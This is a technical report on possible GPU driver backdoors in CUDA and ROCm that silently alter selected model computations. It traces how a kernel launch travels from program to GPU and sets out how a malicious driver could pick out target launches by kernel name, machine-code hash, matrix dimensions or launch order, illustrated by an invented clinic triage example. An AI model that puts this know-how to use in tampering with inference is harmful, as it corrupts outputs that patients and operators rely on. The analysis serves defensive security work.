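# GPU driver backdoors that alter selected computations in CUDA and ROCm

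## What a GPU driver does and what a backdoor in it would be

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. A GPU driver is the software between the GPU and the programs that use it. It turns a program's request, such as multiplying two matrices, into commands for the hardware and signals the program when the result is ready. Most large AI models run on GPUs, usually through CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, or ROCm, AMD's counterpart. Each platform has its own driver.

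Everything a model computes on a GPU goes through the driver or through channels the driver set up. Someone who controls the driver could therefore change what a model computes without changing the model's files.

### Why a model runs as a sequence of GPU kernels

A neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. Each layer holds one or more matrices of weights $W$ (the numbers that training has fixed), takes a list of numbers $x$ from the layer before, and computes

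$$y = Wx,$$

followed by some cheaper steps such as rescaling. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this one product takes about 16.8 million multiplications and about as many additions. But none of the 4,096 entries of $y$ depends on any other, so thousands of threads can work on them at the same time. A GPU has the hardware for that and an ordinary processor (CPU) mostly doesn't. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, put the gain at 10 to 30 times for training image-recognition networks and other popular models. For large language models the security company Trend Micro reckons that training on CPUs could take tens of years.

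The GPU runs the model as separate *GPU kernels*, small programs that each do one step, such as a single matrix multiplication, in parallel across many threads. (The core of an operating system is also called a "kernel". *Hermes Attack* (2020), a paper on stealing neural networks, includes a warning about the two meanings.) A very simple CUDA program copies its input into GPU memory, launches a GPU kernel, and copies the result back. A *kernel launch* is the request that starts a GPU kernel, with its arguments and number of threads.

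Consider a language model with 32 layers of a common design. Each layer multiplies by about seven weight matrices, and its attention step, which relates each word to the earlier ones, adds two more matrix multiplications. The model therefore needs nearly 300 matrix multiplications for every word or word fragment it writes, plus many smaller GPU kernels in between. The driver receives all of this as a long, very repetitive stream of kernel launches, not as a model.

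### The layers in CUDA and ROCm

Several layers of software lie between the model and the chip. The two platforms arrange them in much the same way.

| Layer | CUDA | ROCm | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, built for CUDA | PyTorch, built for ROCm | Anyone who can write to the application's files |
| Runtime and maths libraries | CUDA runtime, cuBLAS | HIP runtime, rocBLAS | Usually the same people, since these often ship with the application |
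| User-mode driver | libcuda | ROCr runtime | An administrator for the machine's shared copy; whoever builds the application, if it carries its own |
| Kernel-mode driver | nvidia.ko | amdgpu with its KFD component | An administrator, who may also need an accepted signing key |
| GPU firmware | Firmware for the GPU's system processor and other controllers | Firmware for the GPU's command processors and schedulers | The vendor, which signs it; the kernel-mode driver loads it |

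Developers write the model in the framework, a library that submits work to the GPU through a convenient interface provided by the runtime. The driver sits below both and has two parts. The *user-mode driver* is a library that each application loads into its own process, where it has only that application's rights. The *kernel-mode driver* runs inside the operating-system kernel with full privilege over the machine. *GPU firmware* is software that runs on small processors inside the GPU, which manage the GPU's work queues and memory.

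On the CUDA side, most of the translation happens in user mode. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes how libcuda handles most requests itself and forwards to the kernel-mode driver only what needs operating-system privilege, such as mapping memory. NVIDIA opened the source code of the more privileged kernel-mode driver in 2022 but kept the user-mode driver closed, so outsiders can't read the source code that turns a request into GPU commands.

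Both parts of AMD's driver are open source. The table's columns don't match exactly, because AMD's *What is ROCR?* describes ROCr as a "thin, user-mode API", and the HIP runtime above it does some of the work that libcuda does for NVIDIA. PyTorch packages for ROCm usually include their own copy of ROCr, whereas libcuda is installed with the driver, and containers (isolated bundles of a program and its libraries) usually use the host machine's copy of libcuda. An altered ROCr could therefore arrive with an application's packages, while an altered libcuda would more likely arrive with the driver.

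The last column of the table matters most for an attacker. Changing the framework takes only the application's own privileges, and that is enough to do damage. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory so that the model gave corrupted answers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a tool to detect such attacks. The driver worked correctly in this test, carrying out the application's requests.

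Changing the kernel-mode driver takes administrator rights, but it doesn't take NVIDIA's cooperation. Yan and her colleagues' own experiment is a harmless example.

Researchers modified and rebuilt the open part of the driver, then used it to record complete batches of commands as libcuda submitted them.

Skill is a further barrier. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes a scheme that sorts GPU malware by the operating-system privilege it needs and by how much its maker knows about the driver's internals. That knowledge is probably becoming easier to acquire. At the end of November 2026, *Плюс 23% производительности без покупки нового железа. ИИ помог переписать драйвер NVIDIA* (Antipov, 2026) reported that AI had helped rewrite NVIDIA's driver, raising performance on older accelerators by 23%. The aim was speed, but an attacker would need much the same understanding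 of the driver.

Security engineers call everything that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold the *trusted computing base*. Wang and Oswald, describing one kind of protected environment, say it includes all the hardware, firmware and software that the design trusts, and that a flaw in any of it endangers the whole. If the guarantee is "this output is what these weights give for this input", then without some further protection or check, the trusted computing base is every row of the table, plus the operating system and the chip.

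### What counts as a driver backdoor

A *driver backdoor* is a function deliberately hidden in a driver. This report covers backdoors that would alter only the kernel launches that meet some condition, the *selection rule*, and handle all other work normally. Three other problems are easily confused with this kind of backdoor.

A *vulnerability* is an accidental flaw. Drivers have many, and attackers exploit them. *Arm Warns of Actively Exploited Zero-Day Vulnerability in Mali GPU Drivers* (The Hacker News, June 2024) describes a flaw in the kernel-mode driver for Arm's mobile GPUs that gave an ordinary local user access to memory the driver had already released. In a more serious case, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced on 6 December 2026 that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers, but did not say which ones. *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor*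 (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the attackers broke into containers and installed malware, and that the breach reached a hypervisor, the layer that keeps one customer's machines apart from another's. An intruder with this access could then install a driver with a backdoor, but that would be a second, deliberate step, and NHN Cloud's notice does not describe one.

A backdoor can also be in the model itself. An attacker who influences training can make a network misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The behaviour is then part of the weights, so an uncompromised driver will reproduce it exactly.

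A *hardware trojan* is a malicious circuit in the chip, so reinstalling the driver does not remove it. *Network-on-Chip Firewall* (2014) describes a test circuit that acted as a malicious GPU. When a certain trigger value appeared in display memory, the circuit planted a keylogger in the operating system.

Installing a clean driver on the same machine can distinguish a driver backdoor from a hardware trojan or a backdoor in the model's weights, because it removes only the driver backdoor. A backdoor in the weights is copied with the model files and normally works on any machine. However, GPUs differ slightly in how they round numbers, so an attacker could in principle train weights whose backdoor activates only on one type of chip. The bad behaviour would then disappear when the model was moved to other hardware, wrongly suggesting that the fault was in the first machine.

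### A model that passes its hash checks

Suppose a clinic runs an open-weight model that sorts patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". Before each start, the clinic hashes the weight files and the application and finds that the hashes match the published values. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

A message comes in about chest pain. The last matrix multiplication gives a score of 2.1 for "urgent" and 1.9 for "routine", which the application turns into a probability:

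$$P(\text{urgent}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.1-1.9)}} \approx 0.55.$$

The message should go to the top of the queue. Suppose a malicious driver alters this one launch so that the first score comes out 0.5 lower. The scores are then 1.6 and 1.9, the probability falls to about 0.43, and the message goes to the bottom of the queue.

If the clinic repeats its hash checks at this point, everything still matches, because nothing the checks cover has changed. The hash depends on $W$. The answer depends on $y$, and the clinic has no hash for $y$, since it didn't know the right answer in advance. Reading the weights back out of GPU memory wouldn't help either: they are intact, and in any case the copy would come back by way of the same driver. (A hash of the *driver's* files might well expose the change, provided that the clinic has a trustworthy value to compare with and an honest machine to compute it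 on.)

Monitoring the application more closely also has limits. Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code and lets another party check the record. *WarpGuard* (2026), a design for extending this technique to GPUs, notes that an attacker can change the code sent to the GPU, or the settings used to launch it, without causing any deviation in the CPU's record.

The clinic is invented, but researchers have produced a similar result with a related attack that remotely altered a model's weights. The security firm Eclypsium published the attack in October 2026, and its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA. 何 (2026) reported in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that one tampered model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and that a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at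 home. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and the user notices nothing. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this attack.

Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an "integrity gap between the trusted artifact that was loaded and the runtime state". The clinic's problem is a slightly worse instance of that gap. Eclypsium's researchers changed $W$, so an accurate reading of GPU memory would reveal the tampering, but a driver that changes only $y$ leaves the weights intact, so checking them would not reveal it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) adds that the host machine is the easiest target and lists graphics drivers among the things that machine relies on.

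### What the public record contains

As of early December 2026, a search of research papers and security news found no documented case of a GPU driver backdoor that alters a model's computations, either in the wild or as a complete laboratory demonstration. The threat is inferred from the architecture, from experiments that each cover part of it, and from one close precedent, the fast16 driver, which falsified selected calculations on CPUs.

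The closest thing to a GPU driver backdoor is a 2017 experiment described in *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs*. Researchers patched NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver while the operating system was loading it, so that the driver gave an unauthorized GPU program access to sensitive CPU memory. The experiment showed that a malicious function can be added to a real GPU driver, but that function exposed memory and did not alter the GPU's computations.

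Other researchers have altered the computations without a malicious driver. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports an attack that exploits electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells to gain write access to GPU memory. The attack changed the code of a GPU kernel there, which made the models that used it less accurate with little effect on speed. The paper describes this as stealthier than corrupting the weights, because users cannot observe the code that resides on the GPU. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes earlier "mind control" attacks that overwrite GPU kernels so that they do nothing, which degrades the network's performance. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites work at the University of Toronto in which flipping a single bit in GPU memory reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

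These results make the idea credible, since a kernel-mode driver already has the kind of access to GPU memory that those attackers had to work to get. They are weaker evidence that a backdoor could alter only selected computations. Wrecking a model's accuracy is much easier than changing a few chosen answers and leaving the rest alone, and any operator who looks at the outputs will notice a model with 0.1% accuracy.

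The absence of known cases should reassure a defender somewhat, but not a lot. There may be little demand for a driver backdoor because an attacker with administrator rights has simpler options, such as stealing the data or, as Eclypsium's researchers did, editing the weights in memory. But a driver backdoor would also be hard to discover by accident. Its effects would look like a model's ordinary mistakes, and on NVIDIA's platform the part of the driver that translates the requests is closed source.

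## How a launch travels from program to GPU

Which part of the driver could alter a launch depends on which part handles it, and the simplest way to find that out is to follow one launch all the way down. Finn, in *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, did this on a GeForce RTX 4090 with a program that adds two lists of numbers, `a` and `b`, and stores the sums in a third list, `c`. Each list holds 1,048,576 numbers. The GPU kernel, named `vadd`, adds one pair of numbers per thread, so the launch needs about a million threads. CUDA groups threads into blocks, and this program asks for 4,096 blocks of 256 threads:

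$$4{,}096 \times 256 = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

A matrix multiplication in a language model has longer code and more arguments, but it takes the same route.

### From source code to machine code

NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, splits the program in two. An ordinary compiler handles the CPU code, while the GPU kernel goes through two more compilers. The first translates it into *PTX*, an intermediate language that looks like machine code for an imaginary GPU with unlimited registers (the small slots in which a processor holds the numbers it is working on). PTX isn't tied to a particular GPU, so it works for many models. The second compiler turns the PTX into *machine code*, which NVIDIA calls SASS, for one particular GPU generation.

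The machine code for `vadd` has 16 instructions. Each thread works out its position in the lists and stops if that position is past the end. Otherwise, it loads one number from `a` and one from `b`, adds them, and stores the sum in `c`. Only one instruction adds the two numbers, and most of the others deal with addresses.

The machine code reads the locations of the three lists from a constant bank, a small region of GPU memory that the driver fills in for each launch. The same 16 instructions therefore add whichever two lists the launch points to. The GPU's output depends on both the code and the arguments, and the driver delivers both to the GPU.

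Finally, nvcc bundles the machine code with a compressed copy of the PTX and puts the bundle inside an ordinary executable file. A hash of that file covers both versions of the GPU kernel.

### Loading the code, and sometimes compiling it

When the program starts, the bundle is still only part of a file. On the program's first GPU call, the CUDA runtime opens libcuda, the user-mode driver, which sets up what it needs to communicate with the GPU. libcuda doesn't normally copy `vadd` to the GPU until the program first launches it. According to NVIDIA's *Lazy Loading*, this has been the default since CUDA 12.2 on Linux and since 12.3 on all platforms. Lazy loading saves time for programs that include large libraries but use only a few of their GPU kernels.

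The driver may therefore still be loading new code long after a model has started up. For example, an unusually long input could require a GPU kernel that has not been used before.

If the bundled machine code doesn't suit the GPU, perhaps because the GPU is newer than the program, the driver compiles the bundled PTX into new machine code. The compiler is a library that NVIDIA installs as part of the driver package, next to libcuda. The driver caches the result on disk, by default in the user's home directory on Linux, to avoid recompiling it. NVIDIA also provides a setting that makes the driver ignore any bundled machine code and compile the PTX instead. GPU kernels without PTX then fail to load, so developers can use the setting to check that a program contains PTX and should be able to run on future GPUs.

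This limits what the clinic can verify by hashing its application and weights. If the driver compiled the PTX, the GPU runs machine code that was not in any file the developer shipped, so no hash the developer published covers it. Even without compilation, the hash covers only the shipped file, and the GPU runs a copy that libcuda made from it.

### From a function call to a launch descriptor

A single line of source code launches `vadd`. The compiler replaces that line with a short routine that packs the arguments into a 28-byte buffer, which holds three 8-byte addresses for the lists and a 4-byte number for their length. The CUDA runtime then looks up the matching GPU kernel and calls the launch function in libcuda.

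NVIDIA's *Execution Control*, the reference for that function, sets out what it takes:

- a handle that identifies the GPU kernel
- the size of the grid (the number of blocks) and of each block, in up to three dimensions
- the amount of fast shared memory to reserve for each block
- the stream, a sequence of operations that run in order
- the arguments

The program usually doesn't have to specify the number of arguments or the size of each one, because the driver reads both from the compiled GPU kernel.

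libcuda therefore has the sizes of `vadd`'s arguments, three of 8 bytes and one of 4 bytes, but the call doesn't label the first as an input or the third as an output. Likewise, when a language model runs, no label marks an address as belonging to the weights of the twelfth layer. The driver has the GPU kernel's name and handled the earlier memory allocations and copies, but it has to infer the launch's purpose.

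libcuda uses all this to build a launch descriptor, which NVIDIA calls *Queue Meta Data* (QMD). In Finn's trace it is 256 bytes long. It holds the number of blocks and threads, the registers and shared memory each block needs, the locations of the machine code and of the constant bank with the arguments, and the place where the GPU should report that it has finished. Finn found the 4,096 and the 256 from the source code stored in it as plain numbers.

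The three lists take up 12 MiB in total, and the 256-byte QMD determines what happens to them. The GPU has no copy of the programmer's source code to check the QMD against, so if the QMD pointed to different machine code or different arguments, the GPU would use those instead.

### The pushbuffer, the queue and the doorbell

A CPU can't call a function on the GPU directly. It leaves commands in memory and notifies the GPU that they are there. NVIDIA's hardware manual for its Volta generation gives four steps, all of which a user-mode driver can carry out itself:

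1. Write the commands into an area of memory called the *pushbuffer*. For `vadd`, the commands include the QMD.
2. Add an entry to the *GPFIFO*, a circular queue. The entry gives the address and length of the new stretch of pushbuffer.
3. Advance a counter that marks how far the driver has filled the queue.
4. Write the number of the channel to the *doorbell*. A channel is one such queue together with its saved state, and the doorbell is a register on the GPU that the driver writes to as though it were ordinary memory.

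The doorbell write only identifies which channel has work. The GPU then reads the counter, follows the new queue entry to the pushbuffer and fetches the commands by *DMA* (direct memory access, in which a device reads system memory without the CPU copying the data). It passes the QMD to a hardware unit that distributes the blocks among the GPU's processors. The RTX 4090 has 128 processors, each with room for six of `vadd`'s blocks at a time, so 768 blocks can run at once. The whole job takes a little over five rounds, which Finn measured at 10.78 microseconds.

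The launch function returns as soon as libcuda has rung the doorbell, so the CPU doesn't wait for the kernel to run. When the last block is done, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed place in memory. The copy of `c` back to the CPU begins only after that write. The value shows that the work has finished but doesn't identify what the work was.

The driver also handles the input data. Yan and colleagues found that on their NVIDIA A40, with CUDA 13.0, libcuda writes the data for any copy to the GPU smaller than 24 KiB directly into the pushbuffer, among the commands. For larger copies, it writes only the source and destination addresses and the length, and a separate copy engine on the GPU moves the data. The lists in the vector addition are 4 MiB each, so the copy engine moves them. A patient's message of 500 word fragments, stored as 8-byte numbers, would be 4,000 bytes. If an application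 copied it to the GPU in the usual way, libcuda would write the message itself into the command stream.

Because libcuda is closed source, outsiders have had to piece together parts of this account. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a guide for open-source graphics driver developers, describes the available information on NVIDIA's hardware as a mix of official documents and reverse engineering. The four steps are well supported because they appear in NVIDIA's manual and both traces. Some details are less certain. Finn places the GPFIFO in main memory, whereas Yan and colleagues found it in GPU memory. They used different GPUs and driver versions, which may well explain the difference. Both place the pushbuffer, which holds the commands, in main memory.

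### The same addition on ROCm

On AMD hardware, the compiler produces a *code object*, a file in the standard Linux executable format that contains machine code for a particular GPU model. It usually includes no fallback like PTX, so compilation by the driver matters less here. Each GPU kernel in the file has a 64-byte descriptor that gives the location of the kernel's first instruction and the registers it needs.

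LLVM's *User Guide for AMDGPU Backend*, written for the open-source compiler on which AMD's is based, describes the launch step by step. The edition cited here covers GPUs up to the GFX9 generation, and details differ on later ones. The runtime reserves memory for the arguments and writes them there. According to ROCm's documentation, AMD's GPUs read the arguments directly from that memory, so there is no equivalent of libcuda's copy into a constant bank.

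Next the runtime writes a *dispatch packet* into a queue. The packet is always 64 bytes long and follows the Architected Queuing Language (AQL), a published industry standard. It does the job of NVIDIA's QMD in a quarter of the space, partly because it leaves the register settings to the GPU kernel's own descriptor. The source code of gem5, an open-source hardware simulator, spells out the layout. For the vector addition the fields would be:

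| Field | Size in bytes | Content for the vector addition |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 2 | Packet type, and rules for ordering and memory visibility |
| Setup | 2 | Number of dimensions: 1 |
| Work-group size | 6 | 256 × 1 × 1 |
| Grid size | 12 | 1,048,576 × 1 × 1 |
| Extra memory per thread and per group | 8 | None needed |
| Kernel object | 8 | Address of the GPU kernel's descriptor |
| Argument address | 8 | Where the runtime put the arguments |
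| Completion signal | 8 | Where to report that the work has finished |
| Reserved | 10 | Unused |

A work-group is what CUDA calls a block. The grid size is easy to misread because gem5's documentation gives it in threads, while CUDA gives it in blocks. A launch of 4,096 blocks with 256 threads each therefore has a grid size of 1,048,576 in an AQL packet and 4,096 in a QMD.

The runtime writes the packet type last because the GPU won't start on a packet until its type is set. The runtime then rings a doorbell, much as libcuda does. The GPU's *command processor*, a small processor with its own firmware, reads the packet, sets up the registers, starts the threads, and sends the completion signal when they finish.

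### What the kernel-mode driver sets up beforehand

A launch requires an existing queue, which a user-mode driver can't create alone. In ROCm, ROCr calls the KFD, the compute component of AMD's kernel-mode driver, to create the queue and register it with the command processor.

The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes this kind of setup for an amdgpu interface similar to the KFD's. The application picks a doorbell and reserves memory for the queue and for two pointers, which mark how far the application has written and how far the GPU has read. It passes the addresses to the kernel-mode driver, which checks them and records them in a *memory queue descriptor* (MQD). The GPU can run only a limited number of queues at once, so its scheduling firmware rotates among them, loading each queue's state from its MQD when its turn comes.

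NVIDIA's QMD describes one launch, whereas AMD's similarly named MQD describes one queue. That queue may carry millions of launches, but the MQD contains no information about any of them.

NVIDIA's nearest equivalent to the MQD is a 4 KiB block of memory for each channel. According to NVIDIA's Volta manual, the block holds the channel's saved state and points to its page tables, which translate the addresses GPU programs use into physical addresses. The user-mode driver can access only a small part of this state, and the only entry there that it can usefully write to is the counter from step 3.

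### Most launches bypass the kernel-mode driver

Once setup is complete, the user-mode driver submits work directly to the GPU by writing the commands, advancing the counter and ringing the doorbell. It does this without calling the operating system, so the kernel-mode driver does not take part in individual launches. Later arguments about who could alter a launch, and who could notice, depend on this.

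There is good evidence on both platforms that programs can launch GPU kernels without a request to the kernel-mode driver each time. Finn recorded 948 requests from the vector-addition program to NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, but nearly all were one-time setup, and a program that keeps launching GPU kernels makes far fewer after that. According to the Linux kernel documentation, AMD's design is meant to bypass such requests. The aim is to save time, since a language model that needs nearly 300 matrix multiplications for each word fragment would slow down considerably if each one had to go through the operating system.

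A backdoor in libcuda or ROCr would therefore be in the path of every ordinary launch and have access to its parameters. A backdoor in nvidia.ko or amdgpu would by default have much less information: which processes use the GPU, how much memory they have and which queues they have opened. A security tool that logs requests to the operating system has a similar limitation. It will record that a program opened a GPU queue, but it may record very little as the program then launches millions of GPU kernels.

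However, the kernel-mode driver can regain what it is missing, because it sets up the path that launches take. A process can't write to the doorbell register until the driver gives it access. The driver also manages the page tables, so it controls which memory a given GPU address refers to. AMD's driver uses such powers in normal operation. To move memory, it stops the user queues, moves the data, updates the page tables and resumes the queues.

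Yan and colleagues showed that this also works for observing launches. They rebuilt the driver to change how it set up access to the doorbell, so that each doorbell write paused libcuda long enough for the kernel-mode driver to read the new commands. A defender could use the same approach. They took all their timings with the unmodified driver, so they didn't measure how much the interception slows a program. Stopping at every submission surely slows it somewhat, because the direct path was designed to avoid such stops.

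Not every launch takes the direct path. Some parts of some AMD GPUs accept only "kernel queues", for which the kernel-mode driver handles each submission. A GPU kernel can also launch other GPU kernels. LLVM's guide notes that code running on the GPU can write a dispatch packet, in which case neither part of the driver handles that launch.

### CUDA Graphs

Each launch described so far has its own descriptor and passes through libcuda separately. With *CUDA Graphs*, a program instead describes a whole sequence of GPU kernels and memory copies in advance, including which ones have to wait for which. It uploads the description once and can then run the entire sequence repeatedly, with a single call each time.

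Yan and colleagues tested this with chains of 1 to 2,000 small GPU kernels, each of which multiplied the elements of an array by a fixed number. They compared an older version of CUDA with a recent one, each with its matching driver:

| | CUDA 11.8 | CUDA 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU time to launch a graph of 1 GPU kernel | 1.8 µs | 1.9 µs |
| CPU time to launch a graph of 2,000 | 209 µs | 5.9 µs |
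| Commands written for 1 | 328 bytes | 340 bytes |
| Commands written for 2,000 | 45,476 bytes | 2,216 bytes |
| Doorbell writes as the graph grows | Increasing | Always one |

In CUDA 13.0, the launch commands for the longest chain come to about 1.1 bytes per GPU kernel. The QMD for a single `vadd` takes 256 bytes. The launch commands therefore can't fully describe each GPU kernel, and most of that information must have been uploaded earlier. Yan and colleagues did not try to decode the individual graph commands, many of which use publicly undocumented internal NVIDIA terms.

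Software that serves language models often uses graphs this way. It records the kernels needed to produce one token (a word fragment), then replays the recording for each new token after copying the new input into the same place in memory. If the model writes a thousand tokens, libcuda might handle each kernel's launch parameters once, when the program builds the graph, and then receive a thousand near-identical requests to run the graph. The driver still gets the full description of the kernel launches, but before most of the inputs exist.

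Graphs also make launches harder to count from outside. Someone who recorded only doorbell writes would see one event for 2,000 GPU kernels, and would need to have captured the upload to identify them. Even the upload may not show the parameters each kernel ran with. According to NVIDIA's reference, a program can mark a GPU kernel in a graph as updatable from the GPU, which lets another GPU kernel change its parameters without involving the CPU.

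### Information available at each stage

NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver comes in an open version and a proprietary one. NVIDIA publishes the source of the open kernel modules with every driver release, and GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards work only with these. Some older GPUs can also use the proprietary version. Both versions use the same user-mode components, so choosing the open modules doesn't make libcuda any easier to inspect.

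| Stage | Information visible | Layer that handles it | Is its source public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Source code, names, the purpose of each argument | Compiler, usually on the developer's machine | CUDA: mostly no. ROCm: yes |
| Queue setup | Process, memory mappings, queue addresses; no individual launches | Kernel-mode driver, at the user-mode driver's request | CUDA: yes, for the open modules. ROCm: yes |
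| Code loading | Name of the GPU kernel, its machine code or PTX, sizes of its arguments | User-mode driver, including its PTX compiler in CUDA | CUDA: no. ROCm: yes |
| Launch call | Choice of GPU kernel, launch parameters | Runtime, then user-mode driver | CUDA: no. ROCm: yes |
| Writing the commands | QMD or AQL packet; in CUDA, small inputs as well | User-mode driver | CUDA: no, though NVIDIA documents part of the format. ROCm: yes |
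| Replay of a CUDA graph | Which graph to run; few details of its GPU kernels | User-mode driver | No |
| Doorbell write | Which queue has new work | User-mode driver, writing directly to the GPU | CUDA: no, though NVIDIA documents the register. ROCm: yes |
| Fetch and scheduling | All commands and descriptors | GPU hardware and firmware | No, on either platform |
| Execution | The numbers themselves: inputs, weights and results | The GPU's processors | No, on either platform |
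| Completion | That the work has finished | GPU, then user-mode driver | CUDA: no. ROCm: yes, for the driver's part |

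## How a driver could recognise and alter selected launches

A driver that altered every launch would break everything on the machine, and someone would notice within minutes. To alter only some launches, a malicious driver needs a *selection rule*, a condition that each launch either meets or doesn't. The rule can draw on information including the GPU kernel's name, its machine code and the launch parameters. Because no label gives the purpose of a launch, the rule has to use a name or a size as a substitute for what an attacker would care about, such as "the last layer of the clinic's model". The quality of the substitute determines how many models the rule catches and how long it keeps working.

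### Matching the GPU kernel

The simplest rule for selecting launches matches the name of the GPU kernel. Developers use such rules every day to limit how much data they get from a profiler (a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes). NVIDIA's *Training*, a page of examples for the Nsight Compute profiler, shows how to select kernels by exact name, part of a name, or count, such as every seventh launch. AMD's *Kernel naming and filtering using rocprofv3* documents similar filters for ROCm.

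C++ compilers add the argument types to a function's name, so `vadd` in Finn's program becomes `_Z4vaddPKfS0_Pfi`. The letters after `vadd` stand for two lists that the GPU kernel only reads, one that it can write to, and a whole number. The full name therefore marks `a` and `b` as inputs, which the launch call doesn't do.

A GPU kernel's name doesn't identify the model that launched it. Many models rely on the same few libraries for matrix multiplication, so a rule based on the name of one popular library kernel would match launches from many of them. The rule would fail if a developer renamed the kernel, or if a new library version chose a different one for the same operation.

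A hash of the machine code is much stricter because it matches only one compiled version of a GPU kernel for one GPU generation. Recompiling with a newer compiler will usually change the hash, and so can a driver update on machines where the driver compiles the PTX itself.

A rule could also match an instruction pattern, such as a long run of multiply-and-add instructions. Unlike a hash, the pattern can still match after small changes to the code, but it identifies only a type of computation, such as matrix multiplication, which physics simulations and image filters also use.

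A GPU kernel's name can change the machine code it compiles to. In 2025, developers using Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, reported that one of their kernels ran 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster if its name contained "cutlass", the name of NVIDIA's open-source library for fast matrix multiplication. In December 2025 Henry Zhu, writing as maknee in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels*, compiled the same matrix multiplication under two names. The PTX differed only in the name, but the version with "cutlass" compiled to machine code that used 214 registers per thread instead of 188 and had 801 multiply-and-add instructions instead of 787.

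So renaming this GPU kernel would defeat a rule based on its name and also one based on its hash. A loose instruction pattern would still match, since both versions contain about 800 multiply-and-adds. (`vadd` has a single addition.)

maknee could turn the effect off by overwriting the word "cutlass" inside the compiler's own file, which leaves little doubt that the compiler checks for it. The effect on speed varied a lot. One CUTLASS example ran 20% slower without the special treatment, the language-model program llama.cpp gained a little over 1% from it, and Triton's GPU kernels on an RTX 3090 mostly didn't change. Many real projects passed their output checks with the treatment on and off, so it seems to be an ordinary optimisation that rearranges instructions without changing the answer.

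NVIDIA doesn't document how this compiler works. A user on NVIDIA's forum had earlier complained that adding an unused argument of a CUTLASS type changed the machine code. This is consistent with a name-based rule, because the argument's type becomes part of the name. The case is good evidence that such a rule can operate inside closed vendor software and affect widely used programs without most of their developers knowing. However, maknee tested the compiler that developers run on their own machines, so the case isn't evidence of a rule in the driver.

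New GPU generations also make old signatures obsolete. NVIDIA's *Next Generation of FlashAttention* describes FlashAttention-3, a set of GPU kernels for a language model's attention step that uses features of the Hopper generation. It runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its predecessor with 16-bit numbers, so anyone with Hopper GPUs has a strong reason to switch, and a rule that matched the older code would then find nothing.

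### Matching the launch parameters

Grid and block sizes are easy to read but identify very little. AMD's documentation includes a trace of a small program with four GPU kernels, which add, subtract, multiply and divide. All four launches have a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 threads in groups of 64, so a rule based on those sizes couldn't tell them apart. The trace also lists register counts, but these distinguish only division, which uses 12 registers of one type while the other three kernels use 8.

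The matrix dimensions are more informative. A library GPU kernel for matrix multiplication handles many sizes and receives the dimensions as arguments. When a language model multiplies an $M \times K$ matrix by a $K \times N$ weight matrix, the model's design fixes $K$ and $N$. $M$ is the number of tokens that the model processes at once, so it changes with the load.

Even $K$ and $N$ don't single out a model. Meta's Llama 3 8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers and expands them to 14,336 within every layer. IBM's Granite 8B Code has the same two dimensions, so a rule based on them would match both models. They differ in depth, with 32 layers in Llama and 36 in Granite.

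Whoever writes such a rule must also work out in advance which bytes of the arguments hold $K$ and $N$, and a new version of the GPU kernel can move them. Many of the other arguments are memory addresses, which usually change between runs.

Buffer sizes are an indirect way to get at the dimensions. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights takes up

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 32 \text{ MiB}.$$

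A driver may not be able to recognise a model's weight matrices by the size of their memory allocations. Storing 16-bit weights in 8 bits halves their size, and frameworks often request one large block of memory and divide it up themselves, so the driver's record of allocations contains the block but not the individual matrices.

The order of launches is the most specific clue. A language model repeats nearly the same series of GPU kernels in every layer, and the exact series depends on the model's design. It also depends on the software that runs the model, so a rule that matches the series is fragile. For example, PyTorch's developers ran Llama 3 8B and Granite 8B Code entirely on kernels written in Triton, at 76 to 78% of the speed of the usual CUDA versions on H100 GPUs. A rule that matched the usual sequence of CUDA kernels would have missed both models.

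Compiler and library choices can change the sequence of kernel launches that a driver would have to recognise. *Fusion* merges several steps into one GPU kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* describes how PyTorch's compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one kernel, and can also try a Triton version of the matrix multiplication in place of the library's. In vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the sequence depends on which libraries the operator has installed. PyTorch's account of new vLLM kernels notes that the pattern of execution changes if DeepGEMM is missing and vLLM uses CUTLASS-based kernels instead.

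### Reach and precision

A rule that catches many models will also catch many launches that an attacker has no interest in. Suppose a server runs ten language models, including the clinic's, and all ten launch the same library GPU kernel equally often for their matrix multiplications. An attacker wants to affect only the clinic's model. The rule's precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{selected launches from the clinic's model}}{\text{all selected launches}}.$$

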